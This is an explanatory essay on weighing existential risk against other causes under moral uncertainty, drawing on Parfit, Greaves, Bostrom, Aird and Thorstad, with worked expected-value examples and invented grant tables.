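# Reasoning about existential risk across moral theories when most analysts work on one cause

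## Existential risk, causes and moral theories

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential for a good future. Researchers discuss several sources of such risk, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Work on reducing these risks competes for money and people with work on other problems, such as malaria and factory farming, so anyone who awards grants or chooses a career has to rank them somehow. The ranking depends on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant can reduce that likelihood. It also depends on moral theory, because philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be beyond the deaths themselves.

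A hypothetical analyst has worked only on existential risk for six years. She gives a 50% chance to a moral theory on which every future person counts and 30% to one on which only effects on particular people count. She spreads the remaining 20% over theories that start from duties, virtue or the relief of suffering. Her career suits the theory she finds most likely, but it is less clear whether it suits the others. A funder now wants her to say whether existential risk should still come first once she gives every theory she takes seriously its weight.

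### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and identifies two problems with it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern can only be premature extinction. Second, if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing replaced *Homo sapiens*, the species would disappear without a catastrophe. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

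That version still leaves out cases that worry analysts just as much. Suppose an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live in misery. Billions of people remain alive, and humanity may last as long as it would have otherwise, but hardly any of the good that the future could have held will come about. Greaves also lists a war or pandemic whose survivors never again live above subsistence, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. All of these belong under "existential catastrophe" alongside extinction.

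### What it means for a cause to come first

A cause is a broad problem to which people can give money or work, such as existential risk, global health or farm animal welfare. A moral theory is an account of what makes outcomes better or actions right. A worldview combines a moral theory with a funder's or analyst's beliefs about evidence, risk and how change happens. Two funders may share a moral theory but differ in worldview. For example, both may believe that all wellbeing counts equally, whoever has it and whenever they live, but one trusts only randomised trials and buys bed nets, while the other accepts rough estimates and pays for pandemic preparedness. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so the analyst's 50% is a credence of 0.5 in a moral theory.

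The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes the claim that working on a cause does good from the much stronger claim that the cause should come first, and notes that writers often confuse the two. Almost any moral theory gives some reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive. But existential risk may be harder to make progress on than, say, the treatment of farm animals, and perhaps no more neglected. The size of the stakes can make up for that on a theory that makes the future enormously important. If a theory treats the stakes as similar to those of other large problems, reducing existential risk may be worthwhile without being the top priority.

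Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. A separate sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues against one another. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Because the samples were different, the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a person's verdict on one cause in isolation is poor evidence of how they would rank it against others. This may also apply to analysts who work on a single cause, since they mostly judge it in isolation.

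### Expected value

Ranking causes under uncertainty calls for some way of setting a small chance of a large gain against a large chance of a small one. The standard tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add up the products. Coleman and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two rescues:

- A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives in expectation.
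- A certainty of saving one life: 1.00 × 1 = 1 life in expectation.

The gamble's expected value is a hundred times higher, although it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. Some theorists reject this method of comparison and allow a decision-maker to be averse to risk, which is one reason to treat expected value as a tool that relies on assumptions.

The calculation also shows that the option most likely to be best is not always the right one to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an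 expected value of 0 and A has one of 90. She ought to prescribe A, even though it is the one drug she knows is not the best. Similarly, when someone with divided beliefs makes an all-things-considered judgement about causes, the right choice may be an option that would not rank first if they were certain of any one of those beliefs.

Expected value also makes the definition of existential catastrophe more exact. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the philosophers whose definitions are the best known, both write of the destruction of humanity's potential, and one might read "potential" as the best future still possible. Greaves tests that reading on a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. The best future is still possible, so potential in that sense has not fallen at all, and yet the takeover plainly ought to count. She prefers to ask whether the event removes a large fraction of the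 expected value of humanity's future, where the whole of that value is what an immediate, painless extinction would remove. In symbols, with V for expected value before the event, V_C for expected value if the event happens and V_X for expected value if humanity goes extinct at once, the event is an existential catastrophe when

V − V_C > α(V − V_X),

where α is a large fraction; she mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable choices. Put invented numbers on it. Before the takeover there is a 60% chance of a thriving future worth 100 and otherwise a future worth nothing, so V is 60. Afterwards there is a 1% chance of the thriving future and a 99% chance of a bleak one worth 2, so V_C is about 3. Extinction is worth 0. The takeover has removed 57 of the 60 units, or 95%, and it passes even the stricter test.

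That formula uses the badness of extinction as its standard, but moral theories disagree about how bad extinction would be. Someone who thinks a painless extinction would be no great loss needs a different standard, though Greaves expects that even they would call the permanent dictatorship a catastrophe.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the comparison that brings the disagreement out most clearly, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). There are three outcomes:

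1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills 100%. Everyone in the debate can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater.

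In a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the last step kills the remaining 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large by number of deaths. This count omits the last step's other effect, which is to remove any chance that the 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, whoever exists, so those descendants' lives count like any others. Suppose that the survivors recover, that their descendants' lives are about as good as the lives the war cut short, and that the war has no other lasting effects. Then the last step makes a bigger difference than the first if there are more than 7.84 billion descendants, which is fewer people than are alive at the start of the example. Over many centuries there could be far more. The total view doesn't imply that more people are always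 better, because extra people on a crowded planet might lower everyone else's wellbeing by enough to reduce the total, as the online introduction *Population Ethics* points out.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. The 80 million people who die in the last step suffer a terrible loss, but the descendants they would have had do not add to it. If everyone dies, those descendants never exist, so their absence is bad for nobody. On this view, the last step is still a huge catastrophe, but a much smaller one than the step before it.

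Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a version of this view that does not simply ignore people who never exist. She accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and even that existing with a good life is better for a person than never existing. But she proposes that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in that outcome at some time.

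Roberts's test case is a pill, from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, that makes everyone now alive better off but infertile. In her figures, existing people have a wellbeing level of 8 if many of them refuse the pill and 10 if all take it. The future people who exist only if some refuse would each have a level of 10. If these figures can be added, then on the total view refusal is better when there are more than a fifth as many future people as existing ones. On Roberts's principle, the world in which everyone takes the pill cannot be worse, because each person who ever lives in it is better off there than in the alternative.

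Nearly everyone agrees that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create that child. Jeff McMahan, whose account of extinction Roberts is answering, asks why the happiness another child would enjoy is not likewise a reason to create that one. Roberts replies that the two cases differ in where the loss falls. The miserable child exists in the outcome that contains the misery, so the loss counts against that outcome, but the happy child does not exist in the outcome that lacks the happiness, so that loss does not count against it. Her reply shows that one can accept the first reason and reject the second without contradiction, but not that the principle behind this position is true. Someone who feels sure that universal acceptance of the pill would be a disaster will take that case as evidence against the principle.

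Parfit's answer can also be reached without the total view. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses the idea that humanity is itself valuable and that people have reason to conserve it, much as they might conserve something old and irreplaceable. Nobody has found a theory of these matters free of serious objections, and the proofs Greaves reports in *Population axiology* explain why. They show that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on certain lists, although each condition looks compelling on its own. An analyst can therefore sensibly divide her credence among several theories.

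### Three kinds of uncertainty

The analyst faces three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different work. The first is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is this century, whether survivors would recover, how good the long future would be, and what another million dollars would achieve. Evidence bears on all of these questions, even where it is thin. The second is about morality, for instance whether the absence of happy people is a loss, which no measurement will settle. The third is about how to decide when morality is uncertain, for example whether to follow the theory one finds most credible or to let a less credible theory prevail when much more is at stake on it.

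People easily mix up factual and moral judgments. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to a British sample, with 80% dead in the middle outcome to make recovery more believable. Of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the step from 80% dead to extinction greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The share was 50% in a group first reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and extraordinarily good future. Many people in the unprompted group had probably not thought about the future, or had pictured a mediocre one, since a paragraph of text is unlikely to have converted half of the last group to a new moral theory. But nearly a quarter of that group still judged the first step greater, and at least some of them may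 hold something like a person-affecting view.

Schubert and colleagues also put the unprompted question to people who named existential risk as their most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking chose the last step. The sample is tiny, and it cannot show whether the judgement led people to the cause or the reverse. The result is still a warning for the analyst, whose sense that the last step is obviously greater may combine a moral theory, a forecast of a good future, and six years of habit. She cannot tell how much each contributes until she separates them.

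Suppose two analysts both report 60% confidence that existential risk should come first. The first is unsure whether future people count morally, and the second is unsure whether any grant would lower the risk. A good study of past grants might move the second analyst to 90% or to 20% but might leave the first near 60%. If they just average their figures, they lose the information they need to decide what to find out next.

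### The order of work

Each stage uses what the one before it produced, so the order matters.

1. State the judgement. "Existential risk matters most" is too vague to be wrong. "The next ten million dollars will do more good in pandemic prevention than in malaria control" names the options and the resource, and it could turn out false.
2. Split it into conditional judgements, which are verdicts on what is best if a stated theory or assumption is true.
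3. Work out each branch as though its theory were certain, with the best available facts and with the other causes in the comparison. A branch in which existential risk comes out merely good is not yet a branch in which it comes first.
4. Combine the branches into an all-things-considered judgement, by a rule that the analyst states openly and can defend.
5. Check for tunnel vision, the failure to notice or weigh alternatives because one cause takes up all of a person's attention, expertise or incentives. The analyst can probably name thirty ways to reduce the risk of a pandemic and two ways to help farmed fish. If her colleagues work on the same cause, they are unlikely to supply the rest.
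6. Decide where to work. The answer can differ from the ranking, since a person may conclude that another cause deserves the next dollar and still do more good in the field where she has skills and contacts.

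## Splitting one judgement into conditional judgements

"Existential risk matters most" might mean that governments should spend more on reducing existential risk than on any other problem, that the next grant should go to reducing it, or that eliminating it would do more good than eliminating malaria. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) set out the elements of a choice under moral uncertainty. A decision-maker must choose exactly one option from a set, and she has some credence in each of several moral theories. On each theory, each option has a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The slogan specifies none of this, so the analyst has to supply it before she can judge anything.

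### Stating the choice

She first identifies who is deciding and what resources they control. A funder with one grant faces a different question from a government that sets a whole budget, since the first ten million dollars spent in a field may do far more than the hundredth ten million. Then she lists the options, which must be mutually exclusive. "Pandemic prevention" and "existential risk" overlap, because some pandemic work is also existential risk work. If the funder may divide the grant, each way of dividing it is a separate option.

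She also needs a baseline, meaning what would happen if the funder did nothing. Suppose a health programme would save 300 children, but another donor would pay to save 200 of them if the funder stayed out. The grant then saves 100 more children than would otherwise be saved, rather than the 300 it would save if nobody else paid, plus whatever the other donor achieves with the money this frees. Every option needs the same kind of baseline, but an analyst who knows the donors only in her own field can easily account for them there and forget about other donors elsewhere.

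She then lists the moral theories, including ones she finds unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues allow entries to be partial theories, or even single considerations such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, so she does not need complete ethical systems. But any theory she leaves out in effect gets a credence of zero, even if she didn't intend that.

She then judges every option as if the first theory were true, does the same for the second, and so on. This is hard because doubts about a theory tend to affect the scores. For example, she may think a programme is worth 1,000 if future people count, but write down 300 because she doubts that they do. If she later gives the theory a low credence as well, she has counted her doubt twice.

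The analyst assigns credences to the theories only after filling in the scores. Someone who has already put 80% on one theory knows which scores will matter most, and she may fill in the rest carelessly or nudge them towards the answer she expects. The last step is to choose a rule for combining the scores, preferably before seeing what each rule would recommend.

### An invented grant

The following example and its numbers are invented. A funder has one indivisible grant and three options: an existential risk programme, a health programme and a farm animal programme. The funder takes three moral views seriously. On the future-inclusive view, everyone who will ever live counts. On the present-people view, only people alive now count. On the animal-inclusive view, both people and animals alive now count.

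| Moral view | Credence | Existential risk programme | Health programme | Farm animal programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-inclusive | 0.30 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Present-people | 0.45 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Animal-inclusive | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Each row uses its own units, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not yet between rows. If the future-inclusive view is true, the existential risk programme does a hundred times as much good as the health programme, and if the present-people view is true, the health programme does five times as much good as the existential risk programme. The existential risk programme scores 2 in both of the lower rows, but a unit on the present-people view need not be the same amount of value as a unit on the animal-inclusive view. The funder could multiply the whole present-people row by a thousand, making it 2,000, 10,000 and 0, without changing any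 judgement in it.

So the table holds three conditional judgements. Existential risk comes first if the future-inclusive view is true, health comes first if the present-people view is true, and farm animals come first if the animal-inclusive view is true. If the funder has some credence in each view, what they should do depends on the rule for combining the three judgements.

### Facts inside each branch

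A score such as 1,000 already contains factual guesses. The funder does not know that the existential risk programme will avert a catastrophe, and almost certainly it won't. Michael Aird, a researcher who writes on the EA Forum as MichaelA, explains how to handle this in *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*. Within each theory, an action's score is its expected value, with the theory's own judgements of choiceworthiness as the values of the outcomes. In symbols, the score of action A on theory i is

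S_i(A) = Σ_j P(O_j | A) × CW_i(O_j),

where P(O_j | A) is the probability of outcome j if one takes action A, and CW_i(O_j) is how choiceworthy that outcome is on theory i. His full formula also multiplies by the credence in each theory and adds across theories, but the calculation within one theory can stand alone.

His example is a man called Devon who must choose between a fish curry and a tofu curry. On one theory Devon takes seriously, harm to the fish counts for −100. On another it counts for nothing. On both theories, a meal that he enjoys a lot counts for 10. Devon thinks that buying the fish curry has an 80% chance of harming fish and a 95% chance of giving him a meal he enjoys a lot. For the tofu curry the chances are 10%, since his purchase might have side effects, and 50%. Kept separate by theory, the scores are as follows:

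- If fish count, the fish curry scores 0.80 × −100 + 0.95 × 10 = −70.5, and the tofu curry scores 0.10 × −100 + 0.50 × 10 = −5.
- If fish do not count, the fish curry scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and the tofu curry scores 0.50 × 10 = 5.

The two lines use the same probabilities and differ only in the value of the harm. If fish count, the tofu curry is better by 65.5 once the probabilities are included. It was better by 95 in an earlier version of the example, where Devon treated the results of each purchase as certain.

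The same method shows where the funder's numbers might have come from. Suppose the existential risk programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and that averting one is worth 10 million units on the future-inclusive view and 20,000 on each of the other two, with each view using its own units. The programme then scores 1,000, 2 and 2. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, its scores rise tenfold to 10,000, 20 and 20, and it comes first in every row. Any chance above 1 in 2,000 would be enough for that, provided the other programmes' scores stay the same. People who care about the future and people who care about the present may therefore seem to disagree about morality when they disagree only about a probability. If the chance is instead 1 in a million, the programme's score in the top row falls to 10, and it only ties with health there.

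Theories that forbid certain acts fit the scheme too. On some duty-based theories, a lie is wrong whatever its consequences. The relevant outcome is then "having lied", which follows from telling a lie with probability 1. A duty-based theory may also take account of consequences, for instance by permitting a lie that averts a large enough harm. The probabilities of the consequences then matter as usual.

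Some questions are hard to classify as factual or moral. "Are fish conscious?" looks factual, but a person who asks it may want to know whether fish are conscious in a way that matters morally. MichaelA is inclined to think this makes little difference to the arithmetic, as long as the analyst separates the factors in whatever way suits the case. The analyst does need to avoid counting the same doubt twice, once as a low probability that fish are conscious and again as a low credence in the theory on which their consciousness matters.

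The philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen has argued that nobody can plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account together. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument depends on a principle that people have no reason to accept if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be. If this reply is right, attitude to risk is one of the things moral theories differ on, and a theory that calls for caution will need its own way of turning probabilities into scores.

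### Agreeing on a branch

The analyst who advises the funder has a credence of 0.5 in a theory on which all future people count, while the funder's credence is 0.30. They may never settle that difference, but they can still agree on every number in the top row. Someone who thinks the future-inclusive view is almost certainly false can agree too, because a person can accept "if this view is true, existential risk comes first" without accepting the view.

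For the same reason, specialists can work on branches they reject. A malaria researcher who cares only about people alive now can estimate how many deaths the health programme would prevent, which is needed in all three rows. He may be the best person to supply that estimate even for the future-inclusive row, though someone else will have to estimate how those people's survival would affect later generations.

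Conditional judgements also make disagreements and inconsistencies easier to find than a single overall verdict does. Suppose a second adviser writes 20 where the analyst wrote 2 for existential risk on the present-people view. When they compare workings, they find that they disagree about the programme's chance of averting a catastrophe, which he put at 1 in 1,000 and she put at 1 in 10,000. They can then check his other answers. If he left the future-inclusive score at 1,000, he either used a different probability there, which makes no sense for the same programme, or values the future less than she does on that view.

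However, two advisers could agree on a branch while having different theories in mind. "The present-people view", for example, covers several theories, which may differ over children who will be born whatever the funder does. If the difference would change the ranking, the row needs splitting again.

### The law of total expectation

The procedure resembles a standard result in probability theory, the law of total expectation. To find the expected value of an uncertain quantity, one can divide the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, find the expected value in each case, and average the results, weighted by the probability of each case:

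E[X] = Σ_i P(C_i) × E[X | C_i].

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a vaccine arrives in time during a pandemic. The expected number of deaths is 1 million if it does and 11 million if it does not. Overall, the expected number is 0.7 × 1 million + 0.3 × 11 million, or 4 million. Anyone who accepts the four inputs must accept this answer, because the law of total expectation is a theorem.

The moral version would replace the probabilities with credences in moral theories, and the deaths with scores under each theory. But this proposal needs defending, and the analogy fails in several ways.

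A death is the same unit in both vaccine cases, but other branches may share no unit. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes an example from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who compares two forms of utilitarianism that disagree only about what makes a life go well. On one it is pleasure and the absence of pain, and on the other it is the satisfaction of preferences. Each form has well-behaved numbers of its own, but neither determines how much pleasure makes up for one frustrated preference. Someone who gives each form a credence of 0.5 therefore has no exchange rate for averaging them. The funder has the same problem with the three rows of the table.

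Some theories don't supply numbers. On a Kantian theory, lying may be worse than telling the truth, but not by any particular amount. MacAskill and colleagues call such a theory ordinal, since it only puts options in order. An interval-scale theory also gives the ratios between differences, so the gap between the first and second options can be twice the gap between the second and third. Other theories hold that some values are incomparable, and these may leave two options with no order between them. An analyst who writes "7" beside an ordinal theory so that she can take an average has made up information that the theory does not contain. She should write down the order instead and leave the missing numbers to be dealt with at the combining stage.

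### When one moral question changes another

The vaccine cases do not overlap, and together they cover every possibility. Moral questions, such as how strong duties to strangers are and whether future people or animals count, are harder to treat this way one at a time, because what follows from one moral belief depends on what else a person believes. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that other writers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simply, partly because of these "interaction" effects between moral issues.

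The argument for vegetarianism from moral uncertainty is a good example. Even someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine may give some credence to the view that it is seriously wrong. Giving up meat looks like the safe choice, since hardly anyone thinks that eating vegetables is wrong. But the same person may also give some credence to a strong duty to help distant strangers. MacAskill uses a 2016 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that doing as much good as saving a life in a poor country cost about $3,200. A strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up that sum in 40 years. He argues that avoiding meat can add expense even if vegetarian diets are usually cheaper, because a person free to eat whatever is cheapest never has to pay more than a person who must also avoid meat, and will probably sometimes pay less. The argument for giving up meat may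 still succeed, but not by assuming that the diet is free of moral risk.

The funder's table has a gap of the same kind. The farm animal programme's low score suggests that animals count for little on the future-inclusive view, and on the animal-inclusive view only creatures alive now count. The credences 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 add up to 1, so the funder has given no credence to a view on which future people and all present and future animals count fully. Many people would find such a view at least as plausible as either the future-inclusive or the animal-inclusive view. The funder can't work out the missing view's scores by adding the two existing rows, because neither row includes the effect of humanity's survival on future animals. If humanity survives and keeps farming animals for thousands of years, that effect will reach a vast number of animals, for better or worse.

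The solution is to make each branch a complete combination of answers. Two yes-or-no questions give four branches, and three give eight, so in practice an analyst will keep only the combinations that change the ranking. She must also assign credences to the combinations, not just to the separate answers. Suppose she gives 0.5 to "future people count" and 0.5 to "animals count". If the two beliefs are independent, the view that both groups count gets 0.25. If the same arguments for impartiality support both beliefs, the view that both groups count and the view that neither does might get 0.4 each, leaving 0.1 for each of the two mixed views. The credence in each separate answer is 0.5 in both cases, but the branches have very different weights.

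### A published list of cruxes

In March 2020 Michael Aird, who had recently moved from school teaching to research on existential risk, tried to do something like this to his own career. *My personal cruxes for focusing on existential risks / longtermism / anything* (MichaelA, 2021) lists about a dozen cruxes, claims that would change his plans if he stopped believing them, with his credence in each. He suggested that readers write down their own credences before looking at his, to avoid anchoring on them. The list begins with metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, and continues through longtermism to direct work on existential risk in the coming years.

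The cruxes form a single chain, in which each credence assumes that the earlier claims hold. The probability that every claim holds falls quickly as the chain gets longer. With twelve claims at 90% each, it is about 28%. One commenter calculated that twenty claims at 70% each would put the basic case for effective altruism at 0.08%, though his own confidence in it was nearer 50%. He suggested that the gap may arise because the claims are correlated, because people pick figures that sound reasonable, because the conclusion doesn't need every claim, or because the alternatives are no more likely.

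MichaelA thought 50% was much too high a credence that the framework is correct. But he distinguished the credence that a claim is true from the credence that one should act roughly as if it were true, and the second guides decisions. The funder's 0.30 is a credence of the first kind, not a 30% chance that the existential risk programme should get the grant. That chance could turn out to be higher or lower than 30% once the branches are combined.

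A chain of claims also supports its conclusion only if every claim holds. MichaelA says that his list leaves out other arguments for the same conclusion, arguments against it, the comparative advantages of particular people, and the choice among specific risks and interventions. He thinks it plausible that his behaviour would stay much the same if he lost all credence in the first four claims. His spreadsheet partly covers what he would do if a claim failed. Without the second claim, he might go back to video games, stand-up comedy and music, although he suspects he would be happier if he kept working on things that seemed to matter. Without the fourth, he might put all his effort into helping humanity discover moral truths later, if he thought there was a real chance of that, and this could look a lot like reducing existential risk. He is wary of such convenient results, because it would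 be surprising if two very different outlooks had exactly the same best option.

Explicit branches help people find where they disagree, as the discussion under the post shows. MichaelA had put 75% on rejecting suffering-focused ethics, which gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Given that, he put 65% on rejecting a downside-focused approach, which gives priority to making bad futures less likely or less bad. One reader multiplied these to get 48.75% for rejecting both and concluded that MichaelA must be more than 50% downside-focused. MichaelA replied that this doesn't follow, because someone with a mildly suffering-focused view might still work on extinction for factual reasons, for example if it were easier to prevent. He conceded that he was probably close to 50% anyway. They had traced the dispute to whether a suffering-focused view implies a downside-focused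 approach, and the reader had exposed a weakness in the chain, which had no branch for a suffering-focused person who works on extinction.

Another reader, Max Daniel, found it "pretty wild" for someone's whole life to rest on a foundation with a credence of about 1%. His reaction has some force against the chain as MichaelA wrote it, but less if other branches lead to similar work, and a chain can't show whether they do.

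### Independent impressions

That tiny credence had a second problem. MichaelA's spreadsheet gave 0.5% to something like moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He said that, on reflection, he found the view close to nonsensical, but had raised his figure a little because many careful people accept it. He later noticed that he had not raised it nearly enough to take their opinions seriously. In a 2013 survey of philosophers, 56.4% favoured moral realism and 27.7% favoured anti-realism, so perhaps his figure after deferring to others should be near 50%, about a hundred times what he had written. The 0.5% lay somewhere between his own view and one that gave proper weight to other people's, so it was a poor measure of either.

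MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, distinguishes a person's independent impression from the belief she reaches after taking account of who agrees or disagrees with her. Her independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, as far as she knows them, but not on the fact that they hold the belief. His own impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than extinction and deserved more attention than it got. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he moved some way towards their view and used the adjusted belief for his decisions, while still reporting his original impression. The reference entry *independent impression* records an equivalent phrase from Gregory Lewis, "credence by my lights".

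The separation matters because a funder who collects opinions may otherwise count one of them several times. Suppose one analyst gives an 80% chance that a programme will work, and two others give 40% each, for an average of about 53%. After hearing the first analyst's view, the other two each move halfway towards it, to 60%. The funder's average rises to about 67%, although no new evidence has come in. The first analyst's original opinion now makes up two thirds of the average instead of one third, because half of each colleague's estimate comes from hers. If she then takes the average as support from two independent colleagues, she is partly deferring to her own opinion.

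Deference can still be reasonable. As the philosopher Michael Plant commented under the post, a patient with a minor ailment doesn't need to check the doctor's reasoning before taking the medicine. He thought it was a mistake to defer when you understand the other person's reasons and are confident that they have overlooked something. Like the patient, the analyst lacks expertise for much of the farm animal column, so she would do better to borrow a specialist's estimate than to invent one. But she should label it as borrowed, so that the funder doesn't also ask the specialist and count the answer as a second opinion.

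Some readers doubted that anyone can hold both kinds of belief for long without one influencing the other, and after six years among like-minded colleagues the analyst may no longer know which views are her own. Written records at least help with new questions. *EA Concepts*, an online collection of short explanations, recommends that people share their initial impressions in a group discussion even after changing their minds, so that the others learn as much as possible from each person's experience. Each adviser could fill in the funder's table alone before the first meeting and keep that copy, then fill in a second copy after the meeting and note whose opinion changed each score. The funder can then average the first copies, or use the second ones knowing whose views influenced them.

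## If every future person counts: how much is at stake

The existential risk programme scores 1,000 in the top row of the funder's table, where everyone who will ever live counts. That score depends on a guess that averting a catastrophe is worth 10 million units. The number doesn't follow from any moral theory, so even someone certain that the total view is true has to estimate how many people will live, how good their lives will be, and how much of that future averting a single catastrophe would save.

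### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the classic argument that the number is enormous. It has five premises:

1. An advanced civilisation could support an immense number of people. The Virgo Supercluster, a vast region of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. With ten billion people around each star, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, so each second's delay in settling it costs more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the cost would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.
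2. Those lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives are usually worth living.
3. Value adds up across people, so one person's happiness counts no less because many other happy people exist.
4. Value does not shrink with distance in time.
5. People should maximise expected value.

Bostrom thinks the third and fourth premises could be weaker. It is enough if some significant part of what makes outcomes good adds up across people, and a mild discount on future goods would not change the conclusion.

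Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, even though settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, raising the chance of taking it by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of that time. He concludes that standard utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

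That conclusion also needs a premise about how long the danger lasts, which Bostrom does not supply. His percentage point refers to the probability of eventually settling the stars, which requires humanity to survive every danger before then. A grant made today mostly affects the dangers of the next few decades. Suppose settlement is ten centuries away and each century carries a 20% risk of extinction. The chance of reaching it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and removing this century's risk completely would raise it only to about 13%. If the settlers then faced the same risk, they would last about five centuries on average, a tiny fraction of the billions of years in Bostrom's calculation.

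### If the danger never ends

Toby Ord devised a simple model that shows how much depends on this. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, describes it in *High risk, low reward*. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction.

Call the expected value of the whole future V. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r. It then has the value of that century, v, and faces a future exactly like the one it faced at the start, which is worth V again. So

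V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

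f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk, r, cancels out. If r is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same programme raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the programme raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future it saves is proportionally smaller.

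Removing all of this century's risk makes f equal to 1, so it is worth only one century. That is still a great deal, because a century with eight billion people alive throughout contains 800 billion years of life. But few programmes could remove more than a tiny fraction of the risk. Thorstad considers one that removes a trillionth of it, which would gain 0.8 years of life. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could easily be worth more.

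### If the danger ends

Change one assumption. The risk is still 20% this century, but it falls to 0.01% in each later century. Anyone who gets through this century now reaches a future that lasts 10,000 centuries on average, so survival is worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and the gain is

0.02 × 10,000v = 200v.

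With constant risk, the programme was worth 0.1v. It is now worth 2,000 times as much, although it reduces the same risk by the same amount at the same time. Thorstad's programme that removes a trillionth of the risk is now worth about 1,600 years of life.

This can change the funder's ranking. Suppose the 10 million units came from assuming that the danger ends after this century, so that 10,000v is 10 million and v is 1,000. If the risk instead stays at 20%, averting a catastrophe is worth 5v, or 5,000 units. The existential risk programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting one, so its score falls from 1,000 to 0.5. If the other scores stay the same, the health programme at 10 and the farm animal programme at 5 both beat it, even on the moral view expected to favour it most. The claim that existential risk comes first if every future person counts therefore needs a second condition about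 the course of future risk.

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that those that survive become safe. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing risk if Sagan is right, for perilous periods of different lengths. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% in every perilous century. The column for one century applies his formula to the case just described.

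| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

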